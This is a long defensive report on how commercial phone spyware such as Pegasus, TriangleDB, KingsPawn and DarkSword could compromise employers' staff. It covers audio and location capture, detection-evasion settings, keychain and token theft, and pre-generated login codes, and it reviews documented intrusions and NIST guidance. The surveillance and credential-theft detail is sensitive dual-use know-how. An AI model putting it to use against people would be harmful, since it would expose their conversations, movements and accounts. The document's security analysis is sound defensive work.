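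Lookout sells phone security products to employers, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also doesn't describe a test in which DarkSword copied files from a work area. But the technical evidence supports the conclusion. DarkSword's code loosened the sandbox restrictions on the system services it took over, and GHOSTSABER could upload all the files of an app the operator chose. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that GHOSTSABER would treat a work app differently.

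A work area could still help if it were locked during the attack. Some phones let the owner set a separate passcode for the work area and switch it off outside working hours. If switching it off also removes its decryption keys from memory, the work files stay encrypted even while the rest of the phone is unlocked. Suppose an employee switches off the work area on Friday evening and visits a compromised website on Saturday. A program like GHOSTBLADE would copy the private messages and photos and finish within minutes, but it couldn't read the work files. If the employee visited the same site on Monday with the work area switched on, the program could read the work files too.

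The separate passcode does much less against an implant that keeps running, because the implant only has to wait until Monday. An operator who reinfects the phone after each restart could also wait. The employer would gain two days, which is useful only if somebody discovers the infection or restarts the phone in that time.

A work area also doesn't protect work that employees keep on the private side. If a research team discusses its results in a private WhatsApp group, the implant can read the discussion whether or not the official work apps are open. The same goes for a whiteboard photo in the owner's personal photo library, along with any text the phone has recognized in it.

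## What can it hear, see and locate?

An implant that stays on a phone can record conversations, take pictures and track the owner's movements. This live collection can capture things that nobody writes down, such as a discussion about which research idea to drop. But it works only while the implant is running, and the phone must be close enough to pick up what people say. An attacker who infects the phone in the evening can still copy a message that a colleague sent at 10 a.m., but can't recover what the colleague said aloud at that time.

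Lookout says DarkSword's Ukrainian version was "not designed for ongoing surveillance". The program ended after a few minutes, so a microphone recording would have caught only what people near the phone said in that time.

Location is a partial exception, because phones keep some record of where they have been. Lookout lists location history among the data that DarkSword took. A brief infection might therefore reveal where the owner has been, but to track later movements the operator has to keep the implant on the phone or infect it again.

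### How Triangulation recorded conversations

The most detailed public description of a phone implant's microphone software comes from Operation Triangulation. The attackers could add a recording module named "msu3h" to TriangleDB. Kaspersky believes "3h" stands for three hours, the default recording length. The attackers could change this length in the module's settings.

The module recorded only if the phone's battery was more than 10% charged. Kaspersky doesn't explain this rule, but a phone that keeps running out of power may make its owner suspicious. Each shutdown would also remove TriangleDB.

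One setting made the module stop recording when the owner turned on the screen. Kaspersky cites this as one sign of how carefully the attackers avoided detection. With that setting on, the module would work best on a phone that lay untouched on a table throughout a meeting.

Another setting controlled whether the module recorded while someone was capturing the phone's system logs, as a security researcher might do. Each recording also contained short status messages, which gave the reason if the module had stopped early, such as a detected log capture or a lack of storage space.

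The module compressed the sound with Speex, a format designed for speech, and encrypted it with AES, a standard cipher. The attackers instructed TriangleDB to check a temporary folder at intervals and upload any recordings it found, so they would have heard a conversation some time after it took place. If the phone restarted before an upload, they could have lost the recording.

AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the module's settings contained that key. An investigator who recovered both the settings and a recording could, in principle, listen to what the attackers had captured. This would help an employer work out what it had lost, but only if someone got to the phone before the implant and its files disappeared.

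### How large is a recording?

Compressed speech takes up very little space. The size of a recording is:

size in kilobytes = bit rate in kilobits per second × length in seconds ÷ 8

Kaspersky doesn't give the module's bit rate, so suppose it was 16 kilobits per second, which is enough for intelligible speech. A three-hour recording would then be 16 × 10,800 seconds ÷ 8 = 21,600 kilobytes, or about 22 megabytes, roughly the size of nine 2.5-megabyte photos. It would take about nine seconds to upload at 20 megabits per second.

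Compression makes the recording much smaller. The same three hours of uncompressed sound, at a reasonable quality for speech (16,000 16-bit samples per second), would take up about 346 megabytes.

Recording a full eight-hour working day would produce only about 58 megabytes of audio at the assumed rate. A phone can upload that much when it backs up a few photos and a short video. An employer that looked only at how much data its employees' phones sent would probably not notice the recordings. It would have a better chance if it also looked at where the data went.

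### Phone calls and video meetings

Some implants can also record calls. Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams* analyses a sample of iPhone spyware from QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that sold to governments. The sample had functions for recording phone calls and the phone's surroundings, taking pictures with the front or back camera, and tracking location.

This evidence is a few years old. According to SecurityWeek's *Details Emerge on Israeli Spyware Vendor QuaDream and Its iOS Malware*, the version Microsoft analysed was built for iOS 14, and exploits for that system no longer work on newer ones. Microsoft thought the vendor had probably updated its spyware since. Patches change how an attacker gets in, but an implant that gets in can still use the microphone.

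Lookout reported in 2016 that Pegasus recorded WhatsApp calls by inserting its own code into the running app. When a call connected, this code alerted a separate part of the spyware, which began recording. Judging by the file names, Pegasus saved the sound from the microphone and the speaker separately, so the operator would have heard both sides. It recorded calls on Viber, another messaging app, in much the same way.

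End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt the other person's voice to play it. As with group chats, one infected phone exposes everyone on the call.

Many work meetings take place on a laptop. An infected phone on the same desk can record everyone if the laptop plays the meeting through its loudspeakers, but only the employee if they wear headphones. An operator may still learn something from the employee's side of the conversation, especially if the employee is presenting.

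Pegasus's sellers also advertised it as a way to listen to people who were not on a call. Zero Day's *Pegasus Spyware* describes a leaked marketing brochure, apparently from 2016, in which the seller offered to monitor conversations near a phone on a restaurant table or office desk. Vendors exaggerate, so the brochure is weak evidence on its own, but Lookout analysed the software and also found that it could turn the phone into an audio and video recorder.

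### What the cameras and the screen show

A phone's cameras are probably less useful than its microphone for spying on the owner's employer. The phone spends most of the working day in a pocket, or flat on a desk with one camera facing the ceiling and the other against the desk. When the owner picks it up to read, the front camera points at their face and the back camera often points at the floor.

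The camera sometimes has a useful view, such as when a phone on a charging stand faces a whiteboard or a colleague's monitor all afternoon. Pictures can also show who is in a room, which is hard to tell from sound alone if the operator doesn't know the voices.

Screenshots could matter more. Lookout reports that the Android version of Pegasus could take them, as well as use the microphone and both cameras. An employer may let staff read a confidential document in an app that never saves it to the phone, so an attacker can't copy the file from there. A screenshot taken while the employee is reading would still capture the page. The attacker gets only the pages the employee opens while the implant is running, so this is slower than copying a folder.

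Smalley reports in *Research* that a 2026 analysis by Jamf Threat Labs found that spyware can hide the coloured dots an iPhone shows when its microphone or camera is on, so owners can't rely on them.

### Where the owner goes

A phone can find its position from satellite signals, often to within several metres outdoors, but these signals are much weaker inside buildings. Triangulation's location module also collected information about the mobile network, which Kaspersky says was partly to estimate the victim's position when satellite positioning was unavailable.

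A mobile network divides the country into cells, the areas that its antennas cover, and gives each cell an identifying number. The module recorded this number along with codes for the country, the network and the wider area. Anyone with a map of the network's cells can use these to look up roughly where the phone was. This method is less precise than satellite positioning, and may narrow the phone's position to a few streets in a city but only to several kilometres in the countryside.

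The module also tried to impersonate a part of the iPhone's own software that already had permission to use location services. An owner who checked which apps could see their location might therefore have found nothing unusual.

A series of locations can reveal much more than a single one. The journalists Pegg and Cutler (2021) wrote that Pegasus could potentially pinpoint where people had been and whom they had met. Lookout found that Pegasus sent the phone's location constantly, so an operator could have built a detailed record of its movements within weeks.

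The owner's home is the easiest place to find. A phone that is at the same address at 3 a.m. on 20 nights in a month is probably at home. Weekday positions show which office the owner works in, and regular visits elsewhere may reveal a doctor, a school or a place of worship. Losing this information can be worse for the owner than losing work documents, because someone who knows their home and routine can follow or threaten them.

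Location data can also reveal places that the employer has not made public. Suppose three computer hardware engineers start travelling to the same unmarked building outside the city every Tuesday. An operator with their locations might guess that the company is preparing a new data centre. One engineer's phone would be enough to find the building, but three phones make it less likely that the visits are personal.

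An operator can find out who meets whom by comparing the positions of two infected phones. If both are in the same small café for an hour, their owners have probably met. One infected phone may be enough if the operator knows who works at the address it visits. An executive who visits a chip supplier's headquarters three times in two weeks is probably negotiating with it.

Location data can wrongly suggest that two people met. They may have been 20 floors apart in the same office tower, and a satellite fix or cell tower ID usually can't show whether they met. The operator would need other evidence, such as a calendar entry or a recording with both voices.

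### What gets in the way of recording

Conversations in a room can be valuable enough for someone to hide a recorder there. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse an engineer of doing this at OpenAI in September 2026. An infected phone has some advantages over a hidden recorder, because its owner carries it from room to room and charges it, but it is often poorly placed to pick up speech.

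When a phone is in a pocket, the cloth muffles speech and rustles as the owner moves. In a large meeting room, the people at the far end may be too quiet to understand, and in an open-plan office, several conversations overlap. Kaspersky and Lookout describe how the recording software worked but don't measure how clearly it picked up a meeting, so three hours of recording may contain much less usable speech.

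Power is another constraint. Recording speech needs fairly little energy, but using the camera or uploading large files needs more and may warm the phone. Lookout found that Pegasus disabled the phone's "deep sleep" mode to keep working, which would have used some power. Pegasus also monitored the battery and the type of network connection. Lookout thinks it may have checked the connection to judge how much data it could send.

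These checks suggest that the developers expected to have to limit what they collected. An implant that recorded all day might capture more speech for a week, but it might also drain the battery before evening, leading the owner to take the phone in for repair.

An infected phone also records nothing useful from rooms where phones are barred, if employees obey the rule. But people often keep talking after a meeting ends. If they collect their phones at the door and discuss the decision on the way to lunch, the implant may record a good summary of the meeting.

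### From hours of speech to a few useful sentences

Someone also has to find the useful parts, since most of what a phone picks up in a day is small talk, traffic, silence and routine work. Police wiretaps give an idea of the labour this used to require. A court filing by the US Department of Justice (2021) describes how the Drug Enforcement Administration used a contractor to supply people who could listen to intercepted calls and translate them. A spy agency that recorded AI researchers would also want listeners who understood the technical terms, because others might miss important remarks.

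A phone that records eight hours a day for 20 working days produces 160 hours of sound a month, roughly a full-time job for one listener. At $30 an hour, that listener costs $4,800 a month. Listening to 50 phones costs $240,000 a month, and the agency has to find 50 suitable people and trust them to keep the operation secret.

Automatic transcription has removed most of this cost, because software on an ordinary computer can now turn recorded speech into text without anyone listening. At 50 cents per hour of sound, the same 160 hours cost $80, and 50 phones cost $4,000 a month. Both prices are assumptions, but they are so far apart that a large error in either wouldn't change the conclusion.

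The text is also much easier to search. If people speak for a quarter of the recorded time, at 150 words per minute, a month of recordings would contain about 360,000 words. A computer can search these for a project's name almost instantly, and a language model can pick out the passages that seem to be about a particular subject.

When someone had to listen to every hour of audio, an operator had good reason to concentrate on executives and senior researchers. Automatic transcription can make it worthwhile to also record a junior engineer who says something important once a month.

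Transcription works worst on muffled speech and several people talking at once, which phones in pockets tend to record. The software also tends to misspell unusual names, such as a project's internal code name, so a search for the correct spelling may find nothing. If it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the operator may get a technical detail badly wrong. But the transcript still shows roughly when people discussed the subject, so a person can listen to those few minutes instead of the whole month.

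## Which sign-in secrets can it take?

A phone holds secrets that prove its owner's identity to online services, including passwords, session tokens and passkeys. An implant that controls the kernel can copy many of them, and some copies keep working long after the implant is gone. Other secrets work only on the phone itself, so the attacker loses them along with the implant. The employer decides which kinds its staff use for work, and that choice largely determines whether an infection lasting a few minutes gives an attacker access for minutes or for months.

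### Copying a secret and using it in place

Because a password is just text, anyone who copies it can use it a month later on a computer in another country. The owner still has the password, so nothing seems to be missing.

When a phone signs in with a cryptographic key, the service sends it a random number, the phone uses the key to compute a signature for that number, and the service checks the signature. The service never needs to receive the key, so phone makers can put it in a security chip, or in a protected part of the main processor, that computes signatures but has no function for releasing the key. On an iPhone, this hardware is the Secure Enclave.

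An implant that controls the kernel can't simply copy a key out of secure hardware, but it may be able to request signatures, as the phone's own software does. Android Developers' *Android Keystore system* says that an attacker who compromises Android might be able to use any app's keys on the phone, but can't extract those that secure hardware protects. According to the Android Open Source Project, the trusted software that holds the raw keys also checks each key's conditions before allowing its use.

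An attacker gains less from using a key on the phone than from copying it. The attacker can use the key only while the implant is running and the phone is online, and a restart interrupts that access. But one signature may be enough to sign in. The service then issues a session token, which the attacker may be able to copy and use elsewhere. Access can therefore outlast the implant even if the key never leaves the chip.

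Secure hardware can also have flaws. Several generations of Samsung's flagship phones, from the Galaxy S8 to the S21, had design flaws that could let an attacker who controlled Android extract protected keys. Some Android phones now include StrongBox, a security component with its own processor and storage. Android's developer documentation describes it as better isolated than a protected area of the main processor.

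### Saved passwords

An iPhone stores saved passwords in the keychain. According to Apple's *Keychain data protection*, decrypting one always involves the Secure Enclave. But the phone needs the decrypted password to use it, so an implant that controls the kernel can get it too. The encryption mainly limits when the implant can read passwords.

Keychain items follow much the same rules as encrypted files. Passwords for Wi-Fi networks, mail accounts and VPNs (encrypted connections, often to an employer's network) have the looser setting, so they stay readable while the phone is locked. Passwords saved in the Safari browser are readable only while the phone is unlocked.

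TriangleDB's developers planned for this restriction. Kaspersky found that the implant detected when the owner unlocked the phone and then copied passwords, cryptographic keys and certificates from the keychain. Most people unlock their phones many times a day, so the attackers would rarely have had to wait long.

App developers can also require a face, fingerprint or passcode before the phone releases a particular keychain item. Apple says the Secure Enclave enforces this requirement, so an attacker can't skip it just by controlling the kernel. But once the owner passes the check to fill in a saved password, the phone holds that password in readable form and the implant can steal it. A password that the owner doesn't use during the infection might stay safe.

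The same applies to a separate password manager with its own master password. The implant may have to wait for the owner to open it, but many people do that every day.

Apple ties some sign-in secrets, including VPN certificates, to a single device, so an attacker who restores a stolen backup to a different phone can't use them. An implant on the original phone may still be able to take them, because the phone's own software has to be able to use them. An employer gets better protection by having the phone create the certificate's private key inside its security chip.

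Besides the keychain, DarkSword's GHOSTBLADE payload took the names and passwords of saved Wi-Fi networks, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A stolen Wi-Fi password is useful only to someone within range of the network, but if everyone in an office shares one password, changing it means reconnecting every employee's devices.

A stolen password works until someone changes it. If the service also asks for a second proof of identity, the attacker needs another secret from the phone.

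### Session tokens that outlive the implant

Services usually check the password and second factor only at sign-in, and accept the session token after that. An attacker who copies the token can therefore often skip both checks, even if the owner signed in with a hardware security key.

In a 2019 analysis for Project Zero, Beer examined an implant that attackers had installed on iPhones through compromised websites. He ran it on his own iPhone 8 and built a server to control it. The implant uploaded the phone's keychain, which contained a long-lived token that Google's apps used to reach the owner's account. Beer used the token to open the Gmail inbox on a separate computer.

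That implant didn't survive a restart either. Beer warned that the attackers might still be able to use the stolen tokens to keep access to victims' accounts. He showed that this was possible, but not that the attackers had done it. Google may also have changed how its tokens work since 2019.

The implant uploaded everything it stole without encryption, so on an open Wi-Fi network anyone nearby could have intercepted the same passwords and tokens. An employer whose staff had infected phones couldn't have assumed that only the operator held the stolen secrets.

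More recent spyware still collects tokens. GHOSTBLADE took Safari's cookies, which is where browsers usually keep session tokens for websites. Google doesn't report whether anyone used the cookies to open victims' accounts.

How long a copied token works depends on the service. Suppose an attacker infects a phone for five minutes on 1 March and copies a mail token that lasts 90 days. Unless someone cancels the token, the attacker can read the owner's mail until 30 May, including messages that arrive weeks after the phone is clean. If the employer's tokens last only 12 hours, the attacker loses access within half a day. But the employee then has to sign in every day, so employers often allow longer sessions on phones.

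Changing the password ends existing sessions at some services but not others. After an administrator suspends a person's access through central sign-in, individual apps may still accept tokens they issued themselves until those tokens expire.

### One-time codes and approval prompts

A code sent by text arrives as an ordinary message, so an implant that can read messages can read the code. These codes usually expire within minutes and work only once, so a program like GHOSTBLADE, which copied the messages and stopped, would mostly have collected expired or used codes. An implant that keeps running is more dangerous, because an operator who already has the password can start a sign-in and read the new code when it arrives.

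Codes computed by an app rely on a secret that the app and the service agree on when the owner sets them up. The app combines the secret with the time, typically in steps of 30 seconds:

code = f(shared secret, current 30-second interval)

The function that computes a sign-in code from the shared secret is public, so anyone who has the secret can compute the right code on their own computer at any time, without the phone. If the authenticator app stores the secret in a form it can read, an implant that controls the kernel can generally copy it.

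Security specialists usually prefer app codes to text codes, because an attacker can intercept texts by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. But text codes may be safer against a brief infection. Once the implant is gone, the attacker can't see new texts, but a copied app secret keeps producing valid codes. Changing the password doesn't change that secret, so the owner or employer has to cancel it and set up a new one.

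With an approval prompt, the service sends a notification to the phone and the owner taps "approve". Many services also show a number on the sign-in screen and ask the owner to enter it on the phone. This prevents an employee from approving a stranger's sign-in by reflex. It helps much less against an operator who started the sign-in and controls the phone, because they can see the number and may be able to enter it.

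The approval app often signs its answer with a key in the phone's security chip. The implant can't copy that key, so it has to use the phone for each approval. If the app also requires a face or fingerprint scan each time, the operator needs the owner to provide it, knowingly or not. Kaspersky and Google don't describe any implant that approved prompts, so this risk is inferred from how the prompts work.

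### KingsPawn's codes for future dates

KingsPawn, QuaDream's iPhone spyware, combined two of these thefts. Microsoft gave Citizen Lab two samples, which its researchers used to identify at least five victims, some of them infected in 2021. The first sample was a small program that downloaded a larger one. The second, which appeared to be the complete implant, could copy items from the phone's keychain and delete them.

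The implant could also generate iCloud login codes for any date. Marczak and Fossaceca explain that these codes depended only on secret material on the phone and the time on its clock. The operator could therefore have the phone produce codes for future dates and save them.

The operator could use the secret on the phone to generate a supply of future codes, which would serve almost as well as a copy of the secret itself. Signing in once a day for a year would take only 365 codes, which fit in a short text file.

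The same trick doesn't work against a sign-in key that has to sign a random number from the service. The operator can't predict the numbers the service will send later, so they can't prepare valid signatures while the implant is running.

Citizen Lab suspects that KingsPawn's operators used the codes to keep downloading victims' data directly from iCloud. The implant couldn't survive a restart, so access that didn't depend on the phone would clearly have been useful to them. But Citizen Lab inferred this from the implant's code, not from a record of anyone signing in. The operators would presumably also have needed the victim's password, which might have been among the keychain items. Changing that password would then have made the saved codes much less useful.

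Keychain theft has continued since, as TriangleDB and GHOSTBLADE show, but implants that can obtain future sign-in codes seem to be rarer. Google describes no such function in DarkSword's three payloads, and Kaspersky lists none among TriangleDB's 24 commands. Operators could still have added one, since TriangleDB could load extra modules and DarkSword's GHOSTSABER payload could run additional code they sent.

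### Synced passkeys

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key that works only with the website or app the owner created it for, so a fake website can't use it to sign in to the real one. This makes passkeys a strong defence against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password or code.

Many passkeys sync between the owner's devices through a cloud account, so losing a phone doesn't mean losing access to every account. *Syncable Authenticators*, part of the sign-in guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a key that can sync can also leave the device. The cloud service should hold only encrypted copies, but the owner's phone has to be able to decrypt them.

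An employer should therefore assume that an implant with kernel control might be able to copy a synced passkey. This is a cautious reading of the design, and the published analyses of KingsPawn, TriangleDB and DarkSword don't describe an operator signing in with a stolen passkey.

An attacker might instead get the passkeys through the cloud account. NIST identifies account recovery as a potential weakness because someone who completes it may receive the keys on a new device. Some services also let owners share passkeys with other people. Employers can restrict both through device management, but only for passkeys they manage. If an employee saves a work passkey in a personal cloud account, that account's rules apply.

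Cancelling passkeys can be slow because each service has its own passkey for each user, and NIST notes that no central list exists for revoking them. If an employee has passkeys for 30 work services, somebody has to remove each one separately. If the employee instead reaches those services through central sign-in, removing one passkey and ending the open sessions may be enough.

### What a face, fingerprint or passcode adds

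A passkey bound to the phone stays in its security hardware, so the implant normally can't copy it. The risk depends on how freely the implant can use the passkey on the phone. If there are no further conditions on its use, the implant could request signatures at any time, even while the owner is asleep.

On Android, an app's developer can require the owner to authenticate before every use of a key, or let each authentication unlock the key for a set period. If that period is five minutes and the owner unlocks the phone 50 times a day, the key could be available for up to 250 minutes a day, and the implant could use it any number of times during those minutes. If every use requires authentication, each fingerprint scan allows only one signature.

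According to Android Developers, secure hardware normally enforces this requirement, so controlling Android isn't enough to bypass it. But the implant may control what appears on the screen. In principle, it could wait until the owner expects to approve something, such as opening a banking app, and send the security chip a different request. The owner would see a familiar prompt and approve a sign-in somewhere else.

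The requirement therefore makes misuse slower and riskier for the operator, though not impossible, because the owner has to act each time. NIST calls such a step "authentication intent" and describes it as a defence against malware on a device signing an attacker in without the owner's knowledge.

A passcode gives less protection against the implant than a face or fingerprint. The owner types it on a screen that the compromised kernel controls, so the implant may be able to record it and enter it later without the owner. The phone compares faces and fingerprints inside its secure hardware, which makes them much harder to imitate from the kernel.

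Many apps accept either the phone's passcode or a face or fingerprint, which makes the passcode the weak point. A developer can allow only a face or fingerprint, but an attacker who has the phone and knows the passcode might then try to add their own fingerprint. By default, Android invalidates keys restricted this way when someone adds a new fingerprint or face, and Apple lets developers impose a similar rule.

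These protections also depend on when the phone was infected. According to the Android Developers documentation, requiring the owner to authenticate generally helps only if the compromise happens after the app creates the key. If the phone is already infected when the employee sets up a passkey, the implant may be able to interfere with its creation.

### Hardware security keys

The phone never holds the secret stored in a hardware security key. An implant on the phone can't use the key while it's in a drawer or plugged into a laptop.

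If the employee uses the security key with the infected phone, the implant might be able to misuse a touch that the owner meant for something else. The key signs a request that the phone passes to it, and most models have no screen to show what the request is for. The implant would have to wait for a new touch to get each further signature.

The session token is a bigger problem, because when the employee signs in on the phone with the security key, the service issues a token to the phone, and the implant can copy it like any other. If the employee uses the key only on a managed laptop, the implant gets neither the key nor the token.

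The table sets out how the eight kinds of secret differ.

| Secret | Where it is | Does control of the kernel expose it? | Does the theft outlast the implant? | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved password | Keychain or password manager | Yes, once the owner has unlocked it | Yes, until someone changes the password | Change the password |
| Code sent by text | Messages on the phone | Yes, when it arrives | No, it expires within minutes | Stop accepting texts to that number |
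| Code computed by an app | Shared secret in the app's storage or the keychain | Usually | Yes, if the attacker copied the secret or saved future codes | Replace the shared secret |
| Approval prompt | Approval app, often with a key in the security chip | The implant may be able to answer prompts | Only through sessions already opened, if the chip holds the key | Remove the phone as an approval device |
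| Session token | Keychain, browser cookies or app files | Yes | Yes, until it expires or the service cancels it | End the session at the service |
| Synced passkey | Keychain or password manager, with encrypted copies in the cloud | Possibly, and employers should assume so | Yes, if the attacker copied it | Remove it from each service |
| Passkey bound to the phone | Security chip | Use in place, but normally no copying | Only through sessions already opened | Remove it from each service |
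| Hardware security key | Separate device | No, though the implant may misuse a touch | Only through sessions already opened | End open sessions; replace the key if someone loses it |

### What US guidance asks for

NIST's current guideline on signing in, by Choong, Regenscheid and colleagues (2025), sorts methods into three levels of assurance. At the second level, NIST requires two different proofs of identity, and the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. At the third and highest level, everyone must use a phishing-resistant method with a key that can't leave its device.

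Synced passkeys can meet the second level but not the third. Federal agencies must use phishing-resistant sign-in for their own staff and contractors, even at the second level. An AI developer can adopt the same rules voluntarily.

Synced passkeys resist phishing because they don't work on fake websites, but an implant might still copy them. For an employer worried about compromised phones, the third level's ban on exportable keys is therefore more relevant than phishing resistance. The ban doesn't stop an implant from using a key on the device that holds it, or from copying the session token issued after sign-in.

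When someone signs in with a passkey, the service receives information that can help it enforce such rules. One marker shows whether the passkey can sync, so an employer can refuse passkeys that do. Another shows whether the device checked the user's face, fingerprint or PIN. If it didn't, NIST tells agencies to count the passkey as only one proof of identity. For their own staff, agencies should also ask for attestation, the manufacturer's evidence of what kind of device holds the key.

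NIST is more lenient with services for the general public. It advises them not to reject a passkey just because attestation is missing, since people might turn to weaker methods instead, such as codes sent over the telephone network, which are vulnerable to phishing. An employer can be stricter because it can give every employee a suitable key.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave similar advice in December 2024 to senior officials and other likely targets of foreign spies. It recommended phishing-resistant sign-in, preferably with a hardware security key, and accepted passkeys as an alternative. It also told readers to stop relying on codes sent by text message.

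### Tokens that work on only one device

Better sign-in methods don't help much if the attacker can copy the token the service issues after sign-in. One remedy is to bind the token to a key in the device's security chip. The service then accepts the token only if the device also proves it has the key, so a copy soon stops working on the attacker's computer.

Google announced such a system, called Device Bound Session Credentials, for Chrome in April 2024 and began with Windows computers. The website issues cookies that expire quickly, and the browser has to use its protected key to get new ones. If a cookie lasts ten minutes, a stolen copy works for ten minutes at most, instead of weeks.

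In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a method for apps called DPoP. The app sends a signed proof along with its token. If the proof depended only on the clock, an attacker could have the phone prepare proofs for future dates, much as KingsPawn could prepare login codes. The standard therefore lets the service require a fresh random value in each proof, which makes proofs prepared in advance useless.

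Binding a token to a phone doesn't stop an implant from using it there. While the implant runs, it can send requests through the owner's apps, and the phone's security chip will supply the proofs. But this access ends when the implant stops running, and the requests come from the phone, so the employer can cut them off by blocking that one device.

Support for bound tokens is still uneven. The service, the app and the device all have to support them, so an employer's mail may use bound tokens while its chat app doesn't. An attacker with the whole keychain can try every token in it and needs only one that works on another device.

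## What has phone spyware taken from defended organizations so far?

Investigators have confirmed spyware on the phones of people who work for a security company, a news network and several governments. They can often establish when an attacker had access to a phone, and sometimes how much data left it, but almost never which messages or files the attacker took.

### Kaspersky's managers

Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation because its own employees were among the victims. According to Kaspersky's *TriangleDB*, the company's experts found the attack while using its own log-analysis system to monitor a corporate Wi-Fi network that served only mobile devices. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, wrote in June 2023 that the system had detected odd traffic from Apple devices at the start of the year. The company then found spyware on several dozen employees' iPhones. The attackers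 had targeted middle and senior managers.

The oldest traces on these phones dated from 2019, so some infections may have gone unnoticed for more than three years at a security company. Kaspersky has not published how long the attackers had access to each phone.

Kaspersky has not said what the attackers took from its managers' phones. The TriangleDB implant could copy the keychain, which stores passwords, and Kaspersky points out that phones can serve as "access keys to work-related services". The attackers may therefore have obtained secrets that would have helped them enter the company's systems.

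Eugene Kaspersky wrote that the attack had not affected the company's business processes or user data. No other victim has made such a clear statement about its internal systems. But the company's technical reports deal with the phones and don't describe how the company checked whether anyone had used stolen passwords or certificates on its servers. A security company also has a commercial reason to reassure its customers.

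Still, Kaspersky was better placed than most victims to notice an intruder. It spotted the infected phones by monitoring its own network closely, then investigated for months. Eugene Kaspersky also said he was confident that his company was not the main target. If he was right, the attackers may have had little interest in its servers.

### Ministers, diplomats and a member of parliament

On 2 May 2022, the Spanish government announced that Pegasus had infected the official phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the defence minister, Margarita Robles. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which protects government communications, found that attackers had broken into Sánchez's phone twice in May 2021, taking 2.6 gigabytes in one intrusion and 130 megabytes in the other. In June 2021 they took 9 megabytes from Robles's phone.

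The Spanish government published more precise figures than governments usually do, but it did not say what the data contained or report that anyone had entered ministry networks. A judge at Spain's National Court investigated the attacks and shelved the case in July 2023 because Israel, where NSO is based, had not cooperated. He reopened it in April 2024 after France sent information about attacks on its own officials.

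The US State Department has disclosed less. In December 2021, Reuters reported that an unknown attacker had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine department employees over the previous months. They were based in Uganda or working on matters related to it. The Washington Post put the number at 11. Reuters said the employees had linked their Apple IDs to state.gov email addresses, which made them easy to recognize as US officials. NSO says its software can't target phones with US numbers, but these employees were using foreign ones.

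The department has not said what the attackers took. It keeps classified material on separate networks that staff can't reach from an ordinary phone, so the attackers may have collected messages, contacts and conversations without reaching the classified files. In March 2023, US officials said that commercial spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 government employees in at least ten countries.

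More recently, Citizen Lab found that attackers had used Pegasus against Stelios Kouloglou while he sat on the European Parliament committee that investigated Pegasus and similar spyware. After analysing his device, the researchers concluded that the attackers could have had access to confidential documents and the committee's deliberations. Nobody has shown which documents, if any, the attackers copied, but they would not have needed to break into the Parliament's servers to get them.

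### Al Jazeera's phones in 2020

The best measurements are of attacks on journalists. Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) reports that Pegasus operators hacked 36 personal phones at Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, in July and August 2020. The phones belonged to journalists, producers, anchors and executives. One operator spied on 18 phones and another on 15, including one phone that both spied on. Two other operators spied on one and three phones. The researchers linked the two busiest operators to the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with medium confidence. The attackers appear to have used a zero-click iMessage exploit that worked on Apple's newest iPhone at the time.

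Tamer Almisshal, an investigative reporter at the network, suspected that someone might hack his phone. In January 2020 he agreed to let the researchers record metadata about its internet traffic, such as which servers it contacted and how much data it sent. On 19 July, the phone made connections to a server the researchers already knew was part of the Pegasus installation process. Sixteen seconds after the last of those connections, it began contacting three servers it had never used before. It sent them about 270 megabytes over the next 16 hours, and the researchers did not see it contact those servers again.

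Operators also infected the phone of Rania Dridi, a presenter at Al Araby TV in London, at least six times between October 2019 and July 2020. The phone sent about 55 megabytes to Pegasus servers between 13 and 23 July 2020, but sent nothing from 17 to 22 July. The operators infected it again on 23 July, probably because they had lost the earlier implant.

Citizen Lab obtained logs from another iPhone inside Al Jazeera's networks while Pegasus was running on it. The spyware was using the parts of iOS that handle sound, the camera and location. It had also started the built-in program that works with the keychain, and the researchers believe it could reach passwords and other stored credentials. They worked with Al Jazeera's IT team to find the infected phones but reported no intrusion from those phones into the broadcaster's newsroom systems.

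### What the amounts of data could hold

The Spanish and Al Jazeera investigations and Dridi's case give five figures for the amount of data that left a phone. The table shows how much speech at 16 kilobits per second, or how many 2.5-megabyte photos, each amount could hold. Both conversion rates are assumptions, and the real uploads probably mixed different kinds of data.

| Phone | When | Data sent | Equivalent in speech | Equivalent in photos |
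|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez, larger theft | May 2021 | 2.6 GB | About 361 hours | 1,040 |
| Sánchez, smaller theft | May 2021 | 130 MB | About 18 hours | 52 |
| Robles | June 2021 | 9 MB | 75 minutes | 3 |
| Almisshal | 19–20 July 2020 | 270 MB | About 38 hours | 108 |
| Dridi | 13–23 July 2020 | 55 MB | About 7.6 hours | 22 |

At this rate, recording Almisshal without a break for 16 hours would have produced about 115 megabytes, so more than half of the upload was something other than speech, unless the spyware recorded at a higher quality.

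The 9 megabytes uploaded from Robles's phone could be a few harmless photos or about 1.5 million words of plain text, possibly years of messages. An employer that knows only the size of the upload can't tell which it has lost.

### Advertisements that infected Al Jazeera's computers

Another attack, delivered through online advertisements, hit Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025. Citizen Lab's *Counterintelligence for civil society* dates its report on the case to 15 October 2026 and describes it as the first public confirmation of zero-click mercenary spyware delivered by targeted ads. The researchers call the technique AdFection. They attribute the delivery to Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company, and the spyware to Candiru, an Israeli vendor that the United States blacklisted in 2021.

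When someone opens a web page or app with ad space, advertisers bid for it in an automatic auction that takes less than a second. The winner's ad can include code that runs in the browser or app. Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine* explains that many of Discover-Tech's ads contained a small script that contacted the company's server. For most people, the server sent back nothing harmful, although the ad still collected some data about them. For a chosen target, it sent code that made an infection possible. The ad could load in the background without appearing on the screen.

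Discover-Tech's clients could choose victims by advertising ID, browser cookie or internet address. Devices in many offices share one or a few public internet addresses, so a client could in principle have targeted everyone browsing from a particular company.

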